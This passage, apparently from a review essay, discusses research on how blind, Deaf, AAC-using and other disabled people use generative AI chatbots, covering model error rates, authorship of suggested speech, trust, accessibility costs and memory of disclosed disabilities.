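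People welcome the independence partly because they can avoid asking sighted people for help. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* cites earlier research in which more than 60% of blind and low-vision participants preferred asking on an accessibility forum to asking a sighted colleague, often because they didn't want to seem less capable. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that AI tools were beginning to replace requests for help at home, such as asking a relative to read a label.

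But sighted people also catch errors, as when a colleague told Jay that his chart made no sense. A programmer who asks colleagues for less help gives them fewer chances to notice mistakes. Checking the important results with a colleague would let the programmer keep most of their independence, provided they can tell which results are important.

It is unclear whether generative AI helps blind programmers get more done. Sesari and colleagues looked at the public activity of 199 developers who say on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that they have some kind of disability. They compared activity before and after December 2024, when Copilot became free for everyone, and found no broad rise or fall. This is weak evidence either way, because the researchers couldn't tell who used Copilot, and the tool may make work easier without leading to more code.

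### Error rates of current models

Most errors in these studies come from models from 2023 and 2024, and current models make far fewer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

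The researchers then set a stricter standard. A model passed a group of four close variants of a question only if it answered each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed an average of 86% of the groups. A single wrong answer failed a whole group, so the share of wrong answers could be lower than 14%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The five best models passed about 79% of the questions in the purely visual groups, compared with 96% for mathematics and rule-following. People who tried the candidate questions did best on the visual ones and worst on the mathematical ones. The models are therefore weakest at what a sighted helper finds easiest, which is also what a blind person is most likely to need. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy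 for people and also found consistent weaknesses.

The errors are also ones that listeners rarely notice. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting. In about a third of the failures, or two-fifths by another estimate, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If the model counts four keys in a picture of five, a sighted user can see the mistake, but a blind user will find four as plausible as five.

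The results also show how far people can trust software-based checks. For three of the models, the table gives the share of questions each got wrong on one try and on all four tries. The last column is the second share divided by the first.

| Model | Wrong on one try | Wrong on all four tries | Chance that a wrong answer is followed by three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | about 95% |
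| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | about 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | about 52% |

With all 18 models, someone who gets a wrong answer and asks three more times will still not get the right one more than half the time, although the wrong answers may differ enough for them to suspect a mistake. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model, asking again hardly ever helps.

Comparing answers from different tools has a similar weakness, because different companies' models often fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but mostly answered the other three correctly. The tone of an answer also gives little warning of an error. By one estimate, OpenAI's models expressed doubt in 7% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models express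 doubt when they are right, so a hesitant answer may not be a useful sign of an error either.

This makes touch, memory and sighted people more useful than a second opinion from software for somebody who can't check an image, particularly for questions about counts, positions and safety. If everyday descriptions were wrong as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's answers on this test, a person who asked ten questions a day would get a wrong answer every four or five days, usually with no sign of which answer was wrong.

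The rate in assistive use could be higher or lower, because the benchmark didn't test it. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so ordinary questions are probably easier. On the other hand, most of the pictures were generated by AI, and none showed a label that a blind person had photographed at an angle in poor light. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra passed 83% of the groups, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92%.

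## Deaf people and people who use speech devices

Deaf people can read everything a chatbot writes, so they can check many answers that a blind person can't. But many deaf people who sign are reading in their second language.

For *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States. Respondents could take the survey in English or American Sign Language (ASL) and answer the open questions in a signed video. The survey used the term "Text AI" because "generative AI" has no standard ASL sign, and Deaf people already sign MESSAGE-AI or TYPE-AI. The researchers also interviewed nine people according to the published paper, or 11 according to an earlier draft.

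Sixty-eight of the 80 respondents had used a chatbot. ASL was a primary language for 57 and English for 29, and some named both. Fifty-five called themselves Deaf with a capital D, which means belonging to a community with its own language and culture, whereas "deaf" refers to hearing loss.

### Why English can be a second language

ASL has its own grammar and vocabulary and no everyday written form, so a signer has to write emails in another language. A notation called gloss represents signs with English words in ASL order, such as YESTERDAY STORE I GO, but few hearing colleagues would know how to read it.

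Unlike hearing children, who already speak the language they learn to read, many deaf children learn to read English without ever having heard it clearly, often in schools that prefer speech to signing. Some have no fully accessible language in their early years. This is called language deprivation, and it can hold back their education long afterwards.

Even people who build sign language software can be wrong about how common bilingualism is among deaf people who sign. In *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, 60% of machine-learning practitioners gave the wrong answer when asked whether most are bilingual.

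Most people with hearing loss don't sign, however. Hearing Health Foundation's *Access Isn't One Size Fits All* reports that fewer than 500,000 of the 50 million Americans with hearing loss mainly use ASL. One contributor describes how medical staff ordered an ASL interpreter without asking, though the contributor couldn't follow the signing and live captions would have helped most. A text chatbot suits this person very well, but it can be awkward for somebody who thinks in ASL and has to translate every question before typing it.

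About 70% of Huffman and colleagues' respondents used ASL as a primary language, so their survey is a much better guide to signers than to people with hearing loss in general. Someone who lost their hearing at 60, for example, probably doesn't need help with English grammar.

### Better English and less tiring meetings

Respondents mostly used chatbots to make their English more fluent or professional before hearing people read it. They wanted to be clear and to avoid the prejudice that unusual grammar can attract. They reported feeling more confident and less embarrassed. Some used chatbots to simplify academic writing or check facts, and preferred asking a chatbot follow-up questions to using a search engine. One person, who is also autistic and has ADHD, asks ChatGPT for other ways to interpret confusing messages from their family, which lets them avoid "clarifying or feeling stupid".

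Meetings with hearing people are tiring to follow through captions, which can lag behind the speech, contain mistakes and fail to show who is talking. Some respondents had a chatbot summarise the transcript afterwards. This saves effort, but a mistake in the captions can end up in the summary. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report that 13 of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions had been harmed by an error. One caption user in their survey saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. A chatbot summarising that transcript would probably have repeated the date with no sign that it was wrong.

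Huffman and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were writing English with and without a chatbot. Those who were least comfortable without one reported the most improvement. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because people who chose "very comfortable", the top of the scale, for writing without a chatbot could not report any improvement. People also gave both ratings in one sitting, and the researchers did not compare their writing with and without a chatbot, so the ratings measure how much people think chatbots help them.

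### Asking for help with English in English

The main difficulty was writing the request. One respondent, a native ASL user, said "it takes time to generate the right prompt" when the chatbot accepts only text. Of the 68 users, 15 mentioned limited support for sign language, 10 weren't sure how a chatbot could help them, and 7 had trouble understanding its answers.

People who are less fluent in English have more to gain from a chatbot, but they also find it harder to explain what they want and to judge what they get. Explaining has probably become easier since the survey, because current models are good at understanding ungrammatical requests. Judging the answers is a harder problem to fix, because a signer who isn't sure whether their own sentence sounds rude may not be sure about the chatbot's either. Huffman and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask for answers at a fifth-grade reading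 level, which makes the answers easier to understand but doesn't help people predict how a hearing manager will take them. One respondent had a better idea for that, an ASL video explaining why the chatbot chose a particular English sentence.

Many respondents wanted to sign to the chatbot and have it sign back, because ASL is their primary language. Jisc's *Exploring how AI can support deaf and hard of hearing students* (February 2026) still listed AI sign language translation among emerging tools, but treated captioning as established. A chatbot that understood only ASL would not help people who use other signed languages. Gutierrez-Sigut, Lamarche and colleagues (2026), in *Access to information in deaf and hard-of-hearing people*, offered their survey in three signed languages to people in the UK and Spain.

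As a first step, Huffman and colleagues propose training models to read and write gloss. This would let signers keep ASL word order, but they would still have to type. Gloss also captures little of the facial expression and movement that carry much of the meaning in ASL.

Some complaints were about culture. One respondent said that chatbots' idea of professionalism came from "white hearing culture", and that every email began with "I hope this email finds you well", a phrase the respondent "would never say". Another asked ChatGPT and Copilot what "dumb" means. ChatGPT's answer included the old sense of "unable to speak" and a note that it is now offensive, while Copilot's gave only "silly, foolish" and similar meanings. The phrase "deaf and dumb" is part of Deaf history, and this respondent wanted a chatbot to have that information.

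Half of the 12 people who had never used a chatbot said they didn't trust AI, and only three of the 12 would consider trying it. *Real Learner Data Matters* (2024) tested a prototype study tool with deaf and hard-of-hearing learners. All of them had used ChatGPT before, but four had used it only rarely and had since stopped.

Huffman and colleagues recruited participants through Deaf networks and a university. Only one participant was DeafBlind, and the researchers think people who prefer to hide their hearing loss probably did not take part.

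### How a few keystrokes become a sentence

AAC users may have a perfect command of English but compose it slowly. Most people speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, while AAC users typically compose 12 to 18, according to *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025). People who choose letters by pressing a switch average fewer than two words a minute. By the time an AAC user finishes a reply, the others may be talking about something else.

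A language model can reduce how much the user has to type. The user enters a few words, or only the first letter of each word. The software may add context, such as what the other person just said or facts the user has stored. The model then generates one or more sentences that fit the input and any context, which the user can select, edit or reject. The device speaks the result or shows it on a screen.

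The context matters because short inputs are ambiguous. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) gives the example of "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". Typing seven letters instead of 28 characters saves a lot of effort, particularly for people who type with their eyes. Cai, MacDonald and colleagues (2023) built a prototype for them called SpeakFaster. A user would spot the wrong sentence immediately here, but a sentence with the right meaning and the wrong tone is more awkward to deal with.

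Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, had 12 AAC users try a prototype that could extend a short reply, answer questions about the user's life or write a request for help. When someone asked "Hey, how is it going?" and the user typed "OK", the suggestions included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". Someone having a mediocre day might not want to give the second answer.

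The participants thought such suggestions could save them time and physical and mental effort. They especially liked help with making requests, but occasionally none of the suggestions were suitable. It was also important to them that the phrases reflect their own style. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) describes them as enthusiastic but cautious, and worried about language models "undermining autonomy". This was a trial of a prototype in set scenarios, so it shows what people expected to gain more than what they would gain in a year of ordinary conversations.

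### What it costs to fix one word

Suppose an AAC user at a friend's dinner party is exhausted and needs to leave right away, but doesn't want to seem rude. They type "tired home please". The device offers two sentences:

- "I'm getting a bit tired. Could we head home soon, please?"
- "I'm tired. Take me home, please."

The first is polite, but the friend who is driving may finish dessert before leaving. The second is urgent but sounds like an order. The person means something closer to "I'm tired. Could we go home now, please?"

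The figures below are invented, except for the typing speeds. I assume that the faster typist takes 10 seconds to read and select a sentence and the slower one takes 20, and that replacing a word takes twice as long as typing it.

| Seconds needed | At 10 words a minute | At 2 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Type the intended eight words in full | 48 | 240 |
| Type three words and accept a suggestion | 28 | 110 |
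| Accept the first suggestion, then change "soon" to "now" | 40 | 170 |
| Reject both suggestions and type the eight words | 76 | 350 |

Correcting "soon" takes the faster typist 12 seconds and the slower one a minute, while everyone else at the table waits. So slower typists, who benefit most from suggestions, also have the most reason to accept one that isn't quite what they mean. A researcher checking the device's records would see only that the user accepted the suggestion, and might count it as a success.

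Time pressure has this effect in practice too. *I, Robot?* summarises an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Why So Serious?* (2024), which tested prototypes for making timely jokes. Some AAC users gave up a degree of authorship to joke faster, while others worried about authenticity. One participant, quoted in the University of Maryland College of Information's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You*, said that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it".

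### Three months with a personal model

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *I, Robot?*, whose lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He types on his phone and shows people the screen. For seven months he saved everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, which came to 19,764 messages. The team then trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on most of them, and Weinberg used an app that offered the model's suggestions every day for three months in 2025.

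He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about one in 43, and used an average of 7.5 suggested words in those messages. Weinberg and colleagues report average speeds of 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but the speeds varied enormously. He accepted so few suggestions that his overall speed can hardly have changed. He also tended to accept them when explaining his research, which he had done many times before, so he might have typed those messages faster anyway.

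The app was most useful for this sort of set piece. At a meeting in a large company's research lab, it supplied 74 of his words and helped him "shine". It also kept working when he switched between English and Argentine Spanish, and when he started to explain what a knish is, it finished the sentence much as he would have. But it was useless when he was helping a friend fix some code, and he rejected all 130 suggestions it made while he was rushing through an airport.

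Weinberg types about twice as fast as most AAC users, so he had less to gain from the app's suggestions and could easily ignore a bad one. Someone who types two words a minute might accept far more bad suggestions. He also helped design the app around his own habits, which someone buying an app wouldn't have done.

In 114 of the 153 messages, he accepted every word the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the model matched his intentions. But he once accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which was accurate and which he was happy with, although he hadn't originally intended to say it. Accepting a sentence therefore shows that a person is willing to say it, but not necessarily that they had meant to. He also noticed the model gradually steering him towards familiar subjects and vocabulary.

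Before the model was built, Weinberg knew the app was saving his words to train it, so he swore less and avoided dark jokes, thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me". When he wanted to complain about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. The team also filtered out 269 messages with offensive language, partly because Weinberg wanted to decide for himself when to swear. This works for a fast typist, but a slow typist who is offered only polite sentences has to type out anything rude, which often takes too long for a joke to work.

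The suggestions could also embarrass him. When he was introducing himself to someone at an academic event, the model suggested text about his religious background. People read his screen as he types, so they could see suggestions he hadn't chosen, and sometimes mistook them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me".

Another AAC user, an author who visits schools, is more positive in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*. This writer particularly likes tools that turn a few keywords into relaxed banter in nearly real time. But they don't want speed in all their creative work, where slowness isn't always a barrier.

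### Whose words they are

*Let's look before we leap*, a paper from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, reports that AAC professionals worry that a model may alter or invent what a person says, while AAC users worry about the tone and about other people unfairly doubting that the words are theirs. The case of Weinberg's friend shows that such doubts can arise even when the model writes very little. A better model wouldn't remove these doubts and might make them worse, because listeners would find it even harder to tell the model's words from the user's.

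Conversation is also collaborative. When somebody types slowly, a friend may guess the rest of the sentence and work out the meaning with them. Software that completes the sentence first leaves the friend less to do. *Before the Technological Fix* (2026) reviewed 65 papers on AI and AAC and found that 43 treated the problem as technological, while only 11 considered timing and relationships in conversation.

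Some developers want AI agents to speak in meetings on a person's behalf. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, looked to adults who use AAC for guidance on designing such agents, because AAC users have more experience than most people in preparing what a machine will say for them.

Deaf signers and AAC users both use generative AI to produce fluent English at the pace and in the style that hearing, speaking people expect. Both also find that it can make them sound like somebody else, which is close to what autistic people say about masking. Signers can usually change a sentence quickly but may not know whether it needs changing, so an explanation in ASL would help them. Literate AAC users can usually see at a glance that a sentence is wrong but may not have time to fix it. They need faster ways to correct text, such as the option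 in Weinberg's app to accept only the first few words of a suggestion.

One of Huffman and colleagues' respondents thought chatbots should learn from ASL interpreters, who preserve a message's emotional tone and know when to check with the deaf person. Hearing people generally accept that the message is the signer's even though the interpreter chooses the English words, which suggests that a person can be the author without choosing every word. Checking may be harder with AAC users, though. A signer can answer an interpreter's question in a second or two, but an AAC user might need a minute unless the device lets them answer with a single tap.

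## Focus groups on trust, cost and refusal

Deaf signers and AAC users worry about whether a chatbot's words are really their own. Many disabled people also distrust the companies that make chatbots, or the answers they get, and Johnson and colleagues wanted to know why they keep using chatbots despite this. Most earlier studies had looked at one kind of disability at a time, so the team brought together 20 adults whose disabilities included blindness, deafness, dyslexia, chronic pain and paraplegia. Ten had more than one disability.

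### Recruiting and running the groups

The researchers contacted seven US organisations that serve disabled people and recruited participants through four of them, including Divas with Disabilities, and through participants' own contacts. They prioritised people who could talk about disability together with race, language or gender. Participants ranged in age from 18 to 85. Seventeen used generative AI. The researchers also included three who didn't, because people who avoid it still come across it.

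Studies in this field usually rely on individual interviews. Johnson and colleagues preferred groups, partly because developers have often left disabled people out, and in a group participants can support each other and confirm that an experience is shared. That support may also make some opinions harder to voice. For example, a participant with no complaints about AI companies may not want to say so after three others have said they don't trust them. The researchers kept the groups small, let people add to their answers afterwards, and ran two longer sessions for people who used AAC or typed in the chat.

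Three of the four researchers use generative AI and the fourth refuses to. The non-user's role included questioning the others' assumptions about its benefits.

### What Fran, Lex and Kim needed and feared

Fran, who has gastrointestinal and psychological disabilities, uses ChatGPT and Claude. They generally don't trust AI but call it "a means to an end" that "creates access in a world that is fundamentally inaccessible". They say, without giving specifics, that other accessibility tools had never informed their life in the same way. Fran, who is LGBTQ, also worries about what the leaders of some AI companies think of LGBTQ people.

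Lex is a neurodivergent, chronically ill wheelchair user. One or two professors had angrily rebuked them for unprofessional emails, so Lex now writes emails in their own way and has ChatGPT make them professional. Lex is also Indigenous and Mexican, and fears new technology because people have so often used it to harm their communities. With so much information, Lex says, "they can find out ways to hurt us better". Lex also objects to the environmental effects of AI tools and the way companies train them, but says, "I do need them at this point".

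Kim has chronic fatigue and dyslexia, and needs a chatbot to read for her and sometimes to talk to people for her. She appreciates the help she gets from people, but it makes her "feel more disabled". She also enjoys speaking Spanish with ChatGPT, which feels like having someone of her own to talk to. Unlike Fran and Lex, she says she trusts generative AI tools, because she uses them "literally every day".

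### Necessity or confidence

Johnson and colleagues conclude that people like these use chatbots because they have to. They read even Kim's statement as showing "the necessity of use rather than genuine confidence", since she goes on to list what she needs the chatbot for. They add that none of the participants trusted generative AI unconditionally. Kim, for instance, asks her doctor the same questions she has asked the chatbot to see whether the answers match.

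This reading of Kim is hard to justify. People often come to trust something by using it every day without much going wrong, and that trust is a kind of confidence even if they started out of need. Checking health advice with a doctor is ordinary prudence, and few people trust anything unconditionally. The reading is also hard to refute, because it treats both participants who distrust chatbots and participants who say they trust them as supporting evidence.

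People's choices when they have another option are better evidence. Thomas, who is blind and partly deaf, gives documents that may be private to a person he trusts instead of using AI to read them. This suggests that he might use AI for them, reluctantly, if he had nobody to ask. Nicole, a blind designer, had no good way to make visual prototypes before generative AI, and said this had been an obstacle "for years".

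But necessity can't fully explain why participants used these tools, because some, including Kim and Ethan, preferred the chatbot to an alternative they already had. Ethan, who is DeafBlind, has to teach each new human helper how to be with him, because people can get nervous about things they don't understand, such as his equipment. He doesn't have to do this with a chatbot. Thomas switched from Seeing AI to Be My AI because the new app told him when his thumb was covering the camera, so he no longer had to keep retaking pictures without knowing what was wrong.

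People can distrust the company that makes a chatbot and still expect the chatbot to write a good email, which partly explains why some use tools they say they distrust. Lex relies on ChatGPT to understand their speech "when other people have issues", and finds this validating, but distrusts the companies and what they might do with the technology. Amy, who is deaf, says she doesn't trust any generative AI tool because she thinks companies are probably selling her data.

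Reliance in the focus groups also differs from the "compelled reliance" that Elavsky and Bearfield describe. A blind person with no other way to read a chart has to believe the description. Lex may have to use the chatbot, but can read the rewritten email and reject it.

Distrustful use isn't limited to disabled people either. According to Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, two in three Americans who use AI say they don't trust it but use it anyway. To show that disability makes a difference, researchers need to ask disabled and non-disabled users the same questions. In a survey reported in *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) asked 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled AI users to weigh privacy against the independence and efficiency that AI offers. Of the disabled respondents, 36% put privacy first, compared with 43% of the non-disabled respondents.

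We would expect this if disabled people have more to lose by giving up AI, but the gap is only seven percentage points. Disabled respondents were also slightly more likely to prefer a human to AI when one was available. If technical support required an account number, 75% of them wanted a person, compared with 69% of non-disabled respondents.

Blind and low-vision respondents' answers depended heavily on what happened to their data. For reading sensitive information, 60% preferred AI to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. Most would therefore choose a person over a tool that shares their images, which supports Johnson and colleagues' interpretation for anyone who has to use such a tool because no reader is available. The situations were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently with a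 real letter.

Whether someone trusts AI more than a person also depends on who that person is. One participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, trusted AI less than family but more than the volunteers who describe images for strangers. Someone like this could reasonably use AI for a document when no relative is available to help.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest that past harm to a community can deepen its members' distrust, as it has for Lex. The evidence from larger groups is mixed. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that, in a nationally representative survey of 742 people, disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, but Black respondents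 were more positive than white respondents. Lex's reasons may be common among people with a similar history, but they shouldn't be assumed from a person's race.

The focus groups can't show that unconditional trust is rare either, because a sample of 17 users could easily miss people who have it.

### The accessibility taxes

Johnson and colleagues take the term "accessibility tax" from *The Disability Tax and the Accessibility Tax* (Olsen, Cork and colleagues, 2022), which discusses the demands that workplaces and universities made of disabled people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants faced several forms of this tax when using chatbots.

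**Subscriptions and usage limits.** Amy finds the limits on free ChatGPT "very limiting", but she isn't being paid for work and can't easily afford the full version. Although the price is the same for everyone, it can be called a tax on disabled people because they may be less able to wait when the free allowance runs out. Somebody using ChatGPT to follow a class may not be able to stop until the next day, as somebody planning a holiday could.

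Morgan, who is blind, can't tell in advance what a question will cost when a tool charges by the request, so she uses only what is free or included in her subscription. This pricing is hardest on people who need to ask about many small things, such as a blind person who wants a description of every picture on a page.

Most participants were fairly relaxed about telling a chatbot about their disability, although they guarded details such as their address and income. Kim tells it about hers because she doesn't think it can help her otherwise, and Tonya, who has ADHD and diabetes, does the same to get answers that suit her. Maddy, an autistic AAC user, gives a false name.

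Tonya says that her disability "defines me" and has no concerns about sharing it, so it is debatable whether disclosure is a burden for her. But non-disabled people can usually get a usable answer without mentioning their health, and Tonya may not know who will eventually see what she has typed.

Nicole, who is totally blind, says she sometimes has to remind AI of this. When she couldn't tell which items on a form were selected, she gave a chatbot a screenshot and asked. It answered that the ones with red check marks were selected. "Hey, genius, you're talking to a blind person," she replied. The answer may have been accurate, but she had to ask again to get one she could use. A memory feature might spare her the reminders, though the company would then hold the information about her blindness for longer.

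Michelle, who is sensitive to noise, had to keep asking for new versions of some event captions and decided she could have just kept her own. She could stop because she could write them unaided, but Nicole still needed to know what was selected.

The 2023 autoethnography found that checking AI answers can take as much effort as the task itself, and focus group participants described several ways of doing it. Thomas asks a sighted person. Fran gives ChatGPT's answer to Claude, though mainly because they think Claude's writing is more personable. Tonya compares answers with Google, but Google now includes AI-written answers in its search results, so she may sometimes be checking one model against another.

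Kim's way of checking the chatbot's answers is the most discreet. She asks her doctor roughly the same questions, and doesn't have to admit that she used a chatbot. This takes up part of a short appointment, and she doesn't know whether an answer was right until then. Lex pointed out that people with "limited spoons" may have no energy left for checking at all.

People can often reduce one of these taxes only by increasing another. Tonya gives more personal information to get a suitable answer sooner. Ethan runs AI models on his own computer, so his data stays there and he can train the models on his own circumstances, but few people have the skill to set this up. Someone who checks one chatbot's answers against another's may need two subscriptions.

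A weakness of the concept is that everybody rewords prompts and checks answers. Only the extra effort disabled people make is a tax on disability, and Johnson and colleagues had no non-disabled participants to compare them with. Nicole's second question was clearly extra, since a sighted person could have used the first answer or, more likely, wouldn't have needed to ask. But any careful writer might combine two chatbots as Fran does.

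To reduce these burdens, the researchers suggest putting the source text next to the answer, which is more helpful than a link because the reader does not have to open each page and find the relevant passage. They also want people to be able to record their access needs and language preferences once, and to have privacy settings that work with assistive technology. These suggestions do not address Amy's difficulty with the price.

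### Standard English, white men and stereotypes

Alexander, a Black man with mild dyslexia, types to chatbots in abbreviations and fragments, with the occasional swear word. The chatbots always reply in polished standard English, which he likes. Johnson and colleagues call this supportive code-switching, because the chatbot adapts so that he doesn't have to.

A person could easily welcome standard English in a chatbot's answers but resent it in their own messages, so Alexander's experience need not contradict that of Isaiah, the diarist who disliked what GPT did to a text message. Isaiah was going to send the text to a friend under their own name. Alexander was describing replies addressed to him, and he could be understood without changing how he wrote.

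Participants who spoke other languages had good experiences too. Thomas has ChatGPT describe pictures in Spanish and translate documents for his mother. Amy asked for replies in Pidgin English and got them. But people who wanted Pidgin or African American English generally had to ask for it, whereas chatbots continued in Spanish without being told to.

The complaints were mostly about what generative AI assumed when people didn't specify an identity, and what it produced when they did. A paraplegic woman who makes images for social media usually got images of a white man unless she specified otherwise, and sometimes got "the same white male" even when she did. Tonya found that general answers about diabetes didn't relate to her as a Black woman, so she learned to say who she was before asking. Her problem is potentially more serious, because people can see that a picture is wrong but may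 not know what medical advice leaves out.

Participants also had problems when they specified an identity. Ann, who has chronic pain and uses AI to help make graphics, asked for a Christmas picture of Black women and got several women of "the same type". When ChatGPT wrote Michelle's captions for a youth conference, it filled them with slang that she thought would offend Black teenagers. Tonya wanted her identity to affect the answer, but Michelle objected to a caricature of one, so developers can't satisfy everyone simply by making chatbots respond more strongly to race.

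Thomas, one participant, asked what a piece of Python code would do. In English and Japanese he got an answer about programming, but in Spanish he got information about snakes. He blamed racial and ethnic bias and the lack of diversity among developers. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned from less Spanish text about programming. That would still leave Spanish speakers with a worse tool, but it wouldn't require any prejudice against them. Current models are much less likely to make this mistake.

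Johnson and colleagues conclude that users should decide what counts as access for them, since the same standardised reply can relieve one person and make another feel erased. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should do for someone who hasn't stated a preference, and many people never change the default settings.

### Three people who didn't use generative AI

Sophia, who has severe hearing loss, dislikes how much energy and water generative AI uses. She also distrusts the people who control it, because "we're really kept in ignorance" about their motives. Bond, who has a congenital breathing disorder, fears that AI will somehow misuse personal information. Jasmine, who is Deaf and has several other conditions, fears that somebody could steal her data or imitate her voice. She also finds chatbots awkward because she wants to sign to them and they don't recognize sign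 language.

Johnson and colleagues define resistance as actively refusing generative AI, and distinguish it from selective use. Jasmine only partly fits their definition of resistance. She says she doesn't use generative AI "for now" and might trust it a little more if companies had stricter safeguards. She has also met a barrier that better design could remove. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian study, separates people who lack the knowledge to use chatbots from those who deliberately avoid them. It suggests that deliberate avoidance may be a considered response to a technology that doesn't serve people's needs, which seems close to Jasmine's position.

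Lex, Sophia and some of the autistic people who posted about ChatGPT object to AI's environmental impact, but only Sophia refuses to use AI because of it. The researchers suggest that she can refuse because she has other means of access. But she found Otter, a transcription service, unreliable, often hard to understand and too slow, and wouldn't pay for it once she had used up the free allowance, so she may be managing without good transcription rather than getting it elsewhere.

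The researchers acknowledge that three people are too few to explain refusal, and call for more work on why people reject generative AI or stop using it. The focus group probably missed people with no interest in AI, who are unlikely to spend 90 minutes discussing it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of US adults said they never use chatbots. Of these, 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% gave concern about their personal information and 76% gave doubts about accuracy. Bond and Jasmine also worried about privacy, but none of the three focus-group members is quoted as simply uninterested.

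Pew asked about only five reasons, none of them environmental, so its survey can't show how many people share Sophia's objection.

### Disabled artists and their paperwork

Artists have another reason to refuse, because AI companies may have trained their models on the artists' own work. Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business Administration Tasks?*, interviewed five disabled artists, four in the UK and one in the United States, about marketing, CVs, proposals and other paperwork rather than their art. A freelance artist with little energy who spends an afternoon on invoices may be unable to paint that day.

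The artists who used chatbots for this work described the same benefits as the focus groups. One liked having large tasks divided into "bite size chunks", which suited their ADHD. The American, a textile artist and digital painter with ADHD and fibromyalgia, said that AI lets people with chronic conditions get more done without draining themselves. A subscription cost $30 a month, the artist said, and their partner paid for five accounts because each one limited the number of requests. If all five cost the same, the household paid $150 a month.

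A profoundly deaf designer found it hard to write prompts in English, whose grammar differs from that of British Sign Language. The designer also found the fast-moving text in Perplexity, an AI search tool, overwhelming. A filmmaker with epilepsy worried about a "loss of voice" in proposals, which need some of the writer's personality. Funders may judge an application partly on its voice, so losing it could cost the artist money.

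The clearest refusal came from a digital artist and game designer who is autistic and has ADHD and a connective tissue disorder. They called training AI on other people's work without consent "art theft", and also objected to AI's environmental effects and its lack of regulation in the UK. They feared that clients would eventually decide to "just work with your AI".

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists in the United States, found that participants were more comfortable with AI doing support work. But using a chatbot only for paperwork doesn't answer the game designer's objection to how companies build the models, because a model that writes invoices may still have been trained on art taken without consent.

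Hayward and colleagues report that one artist with ADHD has trouble with organisation and thought AI could help, but considered it irrelevant to game design, where portfolios and contacts matter most. The researchers respond that AI could help with both, for example by giving feedback on a portfolio or researching companies to approach. This might persuade someone who doubts that chatbots are useful, but it wouldn't persuade someone who finds them useful and still thinks using them is morally wrong.

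An artist with ADHD who refuses to use AI gives up help with paperwork they find hard, whereas many non-disabled colleagues would lose only a convenience. This burden resembles an accessibility tax, except that it comes from not using the tool.

Five interviews can't show how many disabled artists would accept that trade-off. Even larger studies may miss the strongest opponents of AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) argues that these critics are unlikely to volunteer for research on using it, and calls for studies devoted to disabled and LGBTQ+ artists who refuse it. Researchers could also ask these artists what help with paperwork they would accept instead.

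## Telling a chatbot about a disability: memory and wrong assumptions

Having to tell a chatbot about a disability is part of the accessibility tax. With a memory feature, users may have to disclose it only once, but they can't easily tell where the information will turn up later. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots and what happens to that information afterwards.

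The participants, whom the paper identifies by number, were aged 25 to 74, and eight had more than one kind of disability. Most had used chatbots for over a year, and several worked in software or assistive technology. For contrast, the researchers included two people who had sharply reduced their chatbot use. Atieh Taheri, who did all the interviews, uses a wheelchair and told participants about her disability, which the team thinks made them more frank. It may also have influenced their answers, because she sometimes gave examples from her own experience, such as a chatbot mentioning her typing speed in unrelated emails.

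### How information should move

The researchers analysed the interviews using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. If a woman tells her doctor that she has epilepsy so that he can choose a safe medicine, he can tell the pharmacist without breaking the norms of a medical appointment, but telling her employer would break them, even if she has never kept her epilepsy secret. Under the theory, whether a disclosure violates privacy can depend on what the information is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions.

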